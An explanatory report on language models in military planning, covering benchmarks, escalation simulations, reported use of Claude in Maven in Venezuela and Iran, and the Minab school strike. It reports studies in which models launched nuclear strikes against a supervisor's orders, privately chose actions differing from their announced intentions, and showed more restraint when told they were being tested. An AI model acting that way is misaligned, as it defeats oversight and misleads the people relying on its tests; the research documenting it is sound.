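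A viable option can still be a poor decision, as when a plan to destroy the depot has the right aircraft, weapon and route but the commander would have done better to wait or to attack a bridge. Scale describes a related danger, "wrong influence", in which a system's recommendations can cut deliberation short or draw attention away from something important. Scale recommends comparing staffs with and without agents, which could measure this if experienced planners judged the decisions without knowing which staff had made them. If the file also contained a recent report of a clinic beside the depot, the judges could count how often each staff found the report before approving the strike.

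## Experiments with language models as planners

Researchers in a laboratory can give the same military problem to twenty models, repeat it many times and publish every answer, which they could not do in a military exercise. But they usually test a model by itself, without the data, software and staff that surround it in Maven or Thunderforge. Their results are therefore good evidence of the mistakes a model makes on its own, but weaker evidence of the mistakes that reach a commander.

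### Workable plans

In an early experiment, described in *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had a language model write courses of action for a military version of StarCraft II, a computer strategy game. The model produced first drafts within seconds and revised them in response to a commander's comments. They reported that it generated sound plans faster than a human expert. They judged the plans by the results of simulated battles, but a plan can win a game while ignoring an order from higher headquarters or a clinic beside a target.

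*MA-Bench*, which Scale AI released in October 2026, grades written staff work. Twenty models each wrote at least three mission analyses for each of ten fictional crises. In one, Operation Gulf Guardian, the President has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, without a United Nations mandate. The staff also have orders to plan for operations ashore and regime change, but not to act on those plans. The model receives twelve documents, including intelligence summaries, lists of forces and legal annexes, and must write a brief of no more than 3,000 words.

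Planning experts wrote 165 yes-or-no items to grade this brief. Some require a fact that one document states outright, such as the declaration of the no-fly zone. Others require the model to combine documents or draw an inference, for example that the staff must keep the protection of civilians visibly separate from the planning for regime change. Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance. Other items deduct 5 or 9 points for errors, such as presenting an uncertain intelligence assessment as fact.

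A separate language model, GPT-5.6, then checks the brief against every item and gives no partial credit. The score is the points earned minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible points. Suppose there were only three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one possible mistake with a 9-point penalty. A brief that met the first two requirements and avoided the mistake would score 14/16, or 0.875, while one that met all three but made the mistake would score 7/16, or about 0.44.

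One brief by Claude Opus 5 lost 5 points for not naming possible allies. One paragraph in the documents names seven governments that might help. The brief cited that paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". Staff would need the names to call the embassies.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.57. The weakest scored 0.30. On average, models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document answered, but only 33 percent of those that needed an inference. They did worst at identifying the information the commander would need for coming decisions, meeting 31 percent of those requirements. At least 60 percent of the missed requirements were omissions, and very few involved a false statement. The typical brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes.

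A score of 62 percent is hard to interpret because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. The word limit explains some of the omissions. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.51 to 0.70 without it, although some limit is realistic because commanders have limited time to read. The grading is reasonable but imprecise. Four qualified planners agreed with one another only moderately, and GPT-5.6 matched their majority verdict 78 percent of the time. Scale sells software that adds tools and agents to models like these, so low scores for the models alone don't hurt its business. But it has released the documents, grading items and graded briefs, so others can check the result.

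The models can therefore write a useful draft of a mission analysis, but a planner would need to go back to the documents to find what is missing, which takes up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions closer to the battlefield. It gave nine models 136 scenarios adapted from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Three language models scored each answer out of 10, with up to 3 points each for choosing the right targets and assigning suitable forces, and up to 2 each for timing and protecting friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged the equivalent of 8.4, while three small models that can run on a laptop averaged about 2.

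The scenarios also contained legal problems, such as human shields and military objectives next to protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92 percent of these tests, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. The small models complied in 31 to 38.5 percent. Across all models, disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27 percent.

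Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro were also two of the three judges, so the ranking of the leading models is less reliable than the gap between large and small ones. Military law experts wrote the checklists that the judges applied. In a sample of 27 scenarios, models matched human experts' legal verdicts about 89 percent of the time with these checklists and 71 percent without them.

Five of the models could also reason at length before answering, which raised their legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. A platform's builder could add this instruction with almost no effort, but even with reasoning, the best model failed more than one in twenty legal tests.

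### Escalation in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of invented nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models more aggressive.

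*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of twelve later models, including OpenAI's o1. Stronger reasoning did not solve the problem seen in earlier models, and models in the study launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

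GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that seems cautious in one test can behave very differently in another.

Three full nuclear wars occurred. Gemini chose one, and in the other two a rule that simulated accidents replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme action. The 95 percent figure may also include some accidents, which happened in 86 percent of the games. The set-up also encouraged aggression, because the models played leaders in a contest with a winner, and in some games they were told that the opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so it is unclear whether human players would have been more careful.

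*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on single decisions in 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but every model chose to use them in under 2 percent.

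GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models does not fully explain the difference in results. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games, counting accidents. Part of the gap arises because this figure counts games rather than individual decisions. A game contained about 31 decisions on average, and if each carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines and from opponents that also escalated. The situation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model.

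The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, because nuclear powers have different doctrines. An earlier study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Those models often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The United States thus received some of the more forceful advice in one benchmark and the lowest rate of nuclear threats and use in the other, so a buyer could not correct for national bias with one fixed adjustment.

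### Repeated questions, changed wording and false reports

In the nuclear benchmark, models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, giving the same answer every time on 72 percent of questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

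The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows considerable random variation and shuffled the order of the options each time. A platform could use a setting that makes the answers more uniform, but this would hide the model's uncertainty without improving the advice.

Models can also be inconsistent when they answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording a question, or asking it again, changed older models' free-form recommendations. Planning documents vary too. A second Claude Opus 5 brief on Gulf Guardian named all seven governments that the first had left out.

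Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how telling models that they were being tested for alignment with human values affected their willingness to start a war. Twenty models rated their willingness from 0 to 100 for all 32 combinations of low and high values for the chance of success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated every combination ten times without being told about the test and ten times with an added opening sentence about it, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

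The sentence lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all twenty models became less willing to fight. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This change occurred mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and the weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall.

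The sentence is much blunter than anything a staff officer would write, and a rating on a scale is very different from a military plan. But the result is a serious problem for testing. A model that recognises a safety test may show more restraint in the test than in use, and the military could approve it because of restraint that its staff never see.

Li and colleagues also tested missing and false information. When they removed 40 percent of the sentences describing a scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and at 60 percent it fell to 0.52. Contradictory reports lowered the score more. When they replaced 40 percent of the tactical information, the score fell to 0.48.

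Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nobody can choose the right target without the necessary facts. The study also had no human officers for comparison. How the models failed is more worrying than their scores. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one and ignore the contradiction, while a careful analyst would have pointed it out or asked for another look. When important details were missing, they often fell back on simple comparisons, such as each side's troop numbers.

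### From the laboratory to a platform

The models tested in laboratories differ from those in military use in several ways, including age. By December 2026, newer versions had replaced most of the models in the crisis studies. Newer models do better at planning. On *MA-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.49 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. There is much less evidence that newer models are also more restrained in a crisis. The military has not said exactly which versions run in Maven or Thunderforge, and they may be older than those the public can buy.

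Military versions may also have different safety filters. On *MA-Bench*, the commercial filter of Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine of the model's fifty briefs mid-sentence, without explanation. During a crisis, a staff could not rely on a tool that did this. A version with fewer restrictions would finish more briefs, but it might also comply with requests that the commercial model refuses.

The escalation studies are least relevant to Maven, where the known uses of language models are searching, summarising and drafting, none of which involves choosing whether to start a war. The studies matter more for Thunderforge, whose agents are meant to help planners test courses of action against likely enemy moves. If an agent played an enemy leader who never concedes, planners might reject a good plan that relied on the enemy backing down. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Thunderforge's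 agents do this.

The main argument against applying laboratory results to platforms is that a platform adds facts and checks from databases, other software, and the officers and lawyers who review the result. Checking targets against an accurate no-strike list could prevent many of the attacks on protected sites in *WARBENCH*. A platform could also ask a model the same question five times and show the staff where the answers differed.

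This argument works well for mistakes that a record or calculation can expose, but less well for omissions and for judgements such as whether an attack would be disproportionate. The models in *MA-Bench* already had all the documents they needed and still left out important facts, so better access to data would not have been enough. An experienced planner, or a second agent with a checklist, might have found some of the gaps. Scale's unpublished test, the source of its 36 percent claim, would support this if the quality of the teams' work held up.

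A platform can also make a mistake more convincing. Suppose one report places a fuel depot in the eastern town and another says it has moved to the western one. The model uses the first report and leaves out the second. The route calculator then gives an exact flight time to the wrong town, the map shows a precise point, and the summary cites a genuine report. The other tools have all worked correctly, and nothing on the screen indicates that the depot's location is in doubt.

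A reader who checked only the citations would also have approved the Gulf Guardian brief that left out the allies' names. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) makes the related point that the way targeting software presents a recommendation can predispose people to accept it. Measuring how often they do so requires experiments on human reviewers, not only tests of models.

A platform probably prevents many of a model's cruder mistakes, such as inventing the location of a clinic. The remaining mistakes are likely to be missing facts and ignored contradictions, which are harder for a busy officer to notice. Omissions were also by far the most common failure in *MA-Bench*, so the platform's checks are weakest against the kind of error models make most often.

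*MA-Bench* can grade a brief from any system, including one with several agents and tools, but the published results cover only models working from a single prompt. Scale could measure how much Thunderforge adds by running its agents on the same ten crises. Jensen and colleagues also recommend independent tests of each system as its users have configured it, because instructions, documents and tools can change a model's behaviour.

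## Reports from Venezuela and Iran

US forces reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and in the war with Iran that began on February 28. Named officials have described this use in general terms, anonymous sources have been more specific, and analysts have inferred the rest from the software's design. Reporters can establish that a headquarters used a system, but what each component did is much harder to establish, because a user who sees a list of targets on a screen may not know which program produced it.

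### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the Maduro operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. According to the copy of the report in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, the Defense Department declined to comment, and the Journal said the operation might also have involved other AI tools. Two sources also told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation.

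None of these sources described Claude's tasks, and Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* noted that they were unclear. It is also uncertain which platform was used. Lawfare mentions reports that Maven supported the capture, while CSIS refers only to an unspecified Palantir system. Claude could have summarised reports about Maduro's guards or compared plans for the assault, but no public evidence favours either possibility.

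According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether the military had used its AI. Michael feared that the software might fail or refuse a request in the next fight and leave troops at risk. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. Michael's fear suggests that operations depended on Claude in some way, but staff may have relied on it for summaries rather than targeting.

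### The scale of the strikes on Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The total had passed 5,500 by March 11, and on April 8 the White House put it at more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the April 8 count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base.

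The pace fell after the first day. Between March 11 and the end of the 38 days, US forces struck about 7,500 targets, or roughly 290 a day. CSIS put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 a day, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). Maven presumably did not slow down during the war, so something else must have limited the strikes, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth attacking. Staff could also prepare target folders for the first day well before the war, but not for a launcher that moved in the third week.

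The opening day is therefore a poor measure of what AI contributed. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* appeared in March, made the same point in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), saying that the 1,000 strikes were not necessarily due to AI.

CSIS nevertheless describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, calls the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If US forces did about half as much 14 years before Project Maven began, Maven can hardly have multiplied their capacity by ten. Cooper and CSIS may be counting different things, but CSIS gives no baseline for its figure.

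Palantir's Shyam Sankar made a much larger claim in an interview excerpted by Democracy Now!. He said that in 2003, roughly 50 to 100 people spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets, whereas in this war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that is literally true, a planner now covers 1,300 to 2,600 times as many targets per week. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes for each target. Sankar was probably describing a single step, such as turning an existing list of targets into a strike plan, because it takes many people to collect and check the intelligence behind 2,000 targets.

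### What officials credited to AI

Central Command confirmed early in the war that it was using AI. In a video released on March 11, Cooper said that its forces had a variety of advanced AI tools that "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". He said the tools helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react and cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. He also said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not name any system. Cooper repeated the main points at a Pentagon briefing on April 16, according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

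"Sift" could mean finding the one useful report among thousands, which would only inform an analyst. It could also mean reducing thousands of possible sites to a list of fifty, which would give the software a large influence over what the force attacks. In both cases people would still make the final decisions, as Cooper promised.

In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), a transcript of an NPR interview, Manson said a Central Command spokesperson had told her that the command used AI tools to generate "points of interest". She described the phrase as military language for everything that comes before a decision to target. By her account, the command was using AI to develop targets, including their location, elevation and description.

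Those details belong in a target folder, so the spokesperson's account places AI in phase two of the targeting cycle, before a board validates the target. The term "point of interest" may also matter legally. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that US officers helping Ukraine in 2022 used a very similar phrase for information that stopped just short of the legal definition of a target. A "point of interest" can therefore be a location for which software has supplied all the target information but which has not yet been approved.

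Other officials credited the platform as a whole. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper. In an April talk quoted in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, retired General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said that Central Command had built a system that could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that Cooper was using it. Kurilla described a long development from data analytics to AI and did not discuss language models separately.

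In CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, Michael gave the closest thing to an official description of Claude's work. He told the network that the department used Claude to synthesise documents and make logistics and supply chains more efficient, among other tasks. He was describing the department in general, and "other tasks" is open-ended. Pigman reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when AFP asked in April how Maven had performed in Iran.

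### The competing accounts of Claude

The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

In this account, "the system" suggests targets. Two other news organisations tied the work to Claude more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). In May, several sources told CNN reporter Lyngaas that AI tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders.

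Defense One reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It treated Claude as an add-on to Maven's older modules and, drawing on Joshi of *The Economist*, said that the model helped synchronise them but did not directly recommend targets.

A longer version of the same analysis, Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), is more tentative. In it, Vincent Carchidi writes that Claude harmonises the other modules "in some unspecified manner" and calls his picture of Maven's structure somewhat speculative. The Defense One article omits both caveats. Carchidi also writes that Claude's functions serve target generation within the larger system, which brings his account closer to the Post's than the shorter article suggests.

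Two anonymous sources described a still narrower role for Claude. A source directly familiar with its military capabilities told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that its main task was sifting intelligence reports, finding patterns and summarising them, and that people still drove the targeting process. A source familiar with the department's use of Claude gave The Independent much the same description and added that people decide which targets to strike. The descriptions are similar enough that they may come from one person. They also fit Anthropic's usage policy, which requires people to make targeting decisions, so a source close to the company would have a reason to emphasise this part of Claude's work.

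Manson's reporting falls between these accounts. She confirmed from her own sources that forces in Iran were using Maven with both computer vision and Claude. She told Bateman that the language models were not finding targets through computer vision but were speeding up the processes that allow a quick decision. Her account rules out the idea that Claude was looking through drone video for launchers, but leaves open the possibility that it proposed targets based on written reports.

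### What "Maven suggested" can mean

Maven contains object detectors, databases, ranking algorithms and a language model, and a suggested target could come from any of them. A detector can draw a box around a vehicle, and a database query can return a site that analysts recorded years earlier. A ranking algorithm can move a site to the top of a list, and the language model can identify a possible target from several reports.

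Suppose an officer types a request for all missile launchers seen near a town in the past six hours, with the most urgent first. Claude turns the request into a search of Maven's records. The search returns the coordinates of forty launchers that detectors found in satellite images and drone video. The launchers then need to be ranked, and Claude writes out the list.

The officer could reasonably tell a reporter that Claude suggested forty targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. An engineer who had worked on the same software could say just as honestly that Claude only connected the other modules, because the detectors found the launchers and the database supplied the coordinates. The Post and Defense One may well be describing the same events from these two points of view.

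The disagreement is over the ranking. If an algorithm scores the launchers by a rule that the staff have approved, such as distance from US forces, Claude only passes on the result. If there is no such rule, Claude has to decide what "most urgent" means, and the order is its own recommendation. Palantir's published tools allow either arrangement. Stanley's March demonstration ranked the aircraft and other assets that could attack a single target, so it doesn't show how Maven orders targets.

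Coordinates are easier to assess. In a well-built platform, the model repeats them from a stored record. But when a model extracts a location from an intercepted message, it creates the record, and a wrong location would look as precise on the map as a correct one.

A Wall Street Journal report from the first week of the war fits this division of work. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, machine vision finds large numbers of targets and can identify particular models of aircraft or vehicle. Users then query the results, for instance by asking for every missile launcher near a hospital, or set alerts. The summary does not specify which program handles the queries, but Maven's language models are meant to interpret requests in ordinary language. The Journal also described AI that combines images, radar and heat signatures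 to assess damage after a strike. Defense One attributes this sort of data fusion to older parts of Maven.

Maven's history partly supports Defense One, because US forces could find targets with the help of AI before Claude was available through Palantir. The military has acknowledged using AI in dozens of strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, according to The Independent, and Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic nine months later. Some of the targets in Iran probably also reached the list with the help of AI other than Claude.

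The list of what US forces struck, however, suggests that there was a lot of work for which Claude was better suited than a detector. The White House count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. A detector can recognise a launcher in a drone video, but it can't tell from a roof that an office building is a command post. Analysts usually need reports, intercepted messages and old records to work that out, and a language model can search and compare these much faster than they can. This is only an inference from the types of target, since analysts may have identified most of these sites before the war and without Claude.

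According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system recommends weapons based partly on stocks and earlier results, and uses "automated reasoning" to assess whether a strike would be legal. Stanley showed something close to the weapon recommendations, but the legal assessment goes beyond anything in the public demonstrations. "Automated reasoning" could mean anything from a search of the no-strike list to a written legal opinion. If software did produce such opinions in Iran, it would have been involved in validating targets, a more serious role than the Post's sources or Defense One described.

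### Where each account places the model

The table translates the accounts into phases of the joint targeting cycle. It assumes planned targets, for which the phases are distinct.

| Account | What the language model did | Phase | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's sources, if "the system" means Claude | Proposed targets, gave coordinates and ranked them | 2 | Recommends |
| Washington Post's sources, if other components did this | Not specified | Unknown | Unknown |
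| Wall Street Journal | Assessed intelligence, identified targets and simulated battles | 2, and planning that influences phase 1 | Informs, possibly recommends |
| Lyngaas | Flagged potential targets | 2 | Recommends |
| CBS News and The Independent | Searched and summarised intelligence reports | 2 | Informs |
| Defense One | Linked modules that generate targets, match munitions and assess damage | 2, 3 and 6 | Informs |
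| Bateman and Manson | Sped up the steps towards a decision | Probably 2 to 4 | Not specified |

Nearly all the accounts place Claude in phase two, and none describes it approving a target or releasing a weapon. They differ mainly on whether it informed the analysts or recommended targets to them, which affects how a mistake would influence the target list. An analyst who receives a poor summary of one report still has to decide whether the site belongs on the list, but if the model has already put the site near the top, the analyst has to find a reason to remove it.

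For dynamic targets, the same work happens much closer to the strike. Kurilla spoke of striking over 1,000 targets a day "dynamically", and Manson thought many targets in Iran would have been on the move or absent from earlier lists. If Claude summarised reports about a launcher that had just appeared, it did so in phase five, perhaps minutes before an attack. There is no public figure for how many of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, so how often this happened is unknown.

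### Later accounts

Reporting after March added detail about the campaign but did not settle Claude's role. Klare wrote in May that commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the combined system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Next Web (2026) described Maven in June as using Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets and help pair them with weapons. Both sources describe the combined system, and Klare does not attribute this passage to an official or a document, so they add little independent support to the Post's account.

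If Klare is right about the new lists, Claude's influence would be easiest to find in the later weeks of the war. DefenseScoop reported that President Trump told Axios on March 11, when US forces had struck about 5,500 targets, that there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces then struck some 7,500 more. Trump may have been exaggerating, or those targets may already have been on the lists. But if staff identified many of them during the war, software that could turn damage reports and new intelligence into further candidate targets would have had far more effect in those weeks than on the first day.

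Manson also told NPR that the military has to be careful about how it asks a model whether a move is sensible or complies with the laws of war, a use that most other accounts leave out. Some parts of the Pentagon had added instructions for the model to check its answer for escalation. People there assured her that this worked rather well, though she thought it needed continual testing. Manson did not connect these questions with any particular strike in Iran. If staff did ask them during the war, they were using Claude for advice on the decision itself, and the laboratory findings on escalation would matter more for Maven than its known uses suggest.

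Maven's records could probably resolve the factual disagreement over Claude. Palantir says its platform logs the actions of people and agents, so an investigator with access could check whether Claude proposed a site, retrieved it from a database or only summarised a report about it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) concluded in March that it was unclear how, and how extensively, the military was using Maven in Iran.

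Congress had little more information in the first weeks. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not know enough to tell whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, and was not looking for such detail, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. After a US strike on a school in Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what part AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reported. They also asked whether and when people review the AI's work. A useful answer would have to cover Claude separately from the rest of Maven.

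## Investigations of civilian harm

Investigators of civilian harm start from one strike and trace it back through the records and checks that led to it. This lets them come much closer to showing what the software contributed than war reporters, who usually describe a whole campaign. But the Pentagon seldom publishes its own findings. The most detailed account of the strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, depends on people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who spoke to Bloomberg.

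### An outdated record

Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on land formerly part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 the school apparently had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter post that summarises Bloomberg's September report at length. Its headline overstates the findings, since the post lists AI as one of three causes.

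US databases continued to list the site as military. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

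That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Some of the target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The weakness behind the Minab strike is therefore older than Maven, and other sites could have had equally outdated records.

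### From the record to the strike

After an order in late February for an extensive assault, staff had much less time to settle the target lists than in past conflicts. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that the military's records still listed the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Maven cut the time spent on the proposed lists from hours to minutes. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

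Some of them reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. The expectation was understandable, because Palantir's 2023 brochure for a very similar target board advertised warnings about intelligence that was going out of date. It is unclear whether Maven had such a warning. If it did, and the warning was based on when someone last reviewed a record, the repeated reviews of the building could have made a false entry appear current.

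The staff could also have used target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Without it, a board relying on a false record can validate a school as a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used vetting.

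Specialists can also compare old and new satellite images to see whether a site has changed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that nobody knew whether the staff had requested this comparison for Minab. Without it, reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But a fair amount of public information showed a school there, so someone who looked beyond the military's own files could probably have found it.

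No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the staff who do this work cut by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 across the department. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

US and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time on February 28. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the evidence pointed to highly accurate guided weapons rather than malfunctioning ones, so the missiles seem to have hit where the staff aimed them.

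The latest UN count is 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, also lists at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded, in an entry updated on October 8. The prosecutor in Minab put the toll at 156, although the categories in his list, as reported in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), add up to 155. Many early reports gave a toll of 175, and a UN letter in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

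### How the explanation changed

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported on March 9 that the Pentagon said it was investigating. A US official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

The New York Times soon reported preliminary findings that outdated targeting data was the likely cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. In April the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made a similar argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), citing two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after US forces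 misidentified them. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so US forces can make such mistakes without its software.

In May, Klare reported that critics of the campaign blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. That month, Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the school strike "correlated" with a US attack, the closest the military has come to accepting responsibility.

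Bloomberg's report in September combined the two explanations. Its sources in the Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures: old intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. This is broadly compatible with the March account of how a school came to be in the database as a military site, since trusting a recommendation without checking it is also a human error. The September report adds an explanation of why nobody caught the mistake.

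Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir did not write the false record. But if officers believed that Maven checked the data, responsibility also depends on what Palantir and the Pentagon had told them about the product. No public account covers the training officers received.

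The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions in the same month. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. On this view, US forces meant to hit the building and took too little care to find out what it was, so the mission did not need to show that anyone knew it was a school.

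In news accounts, Anzalone and Shalev quote the UN mission as finding an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes it as finding a different crime, making a civilian object the target. The mission also concluded that a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, was a US war crime. The United States denies carrying out that strike. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. According to Shalev, its investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

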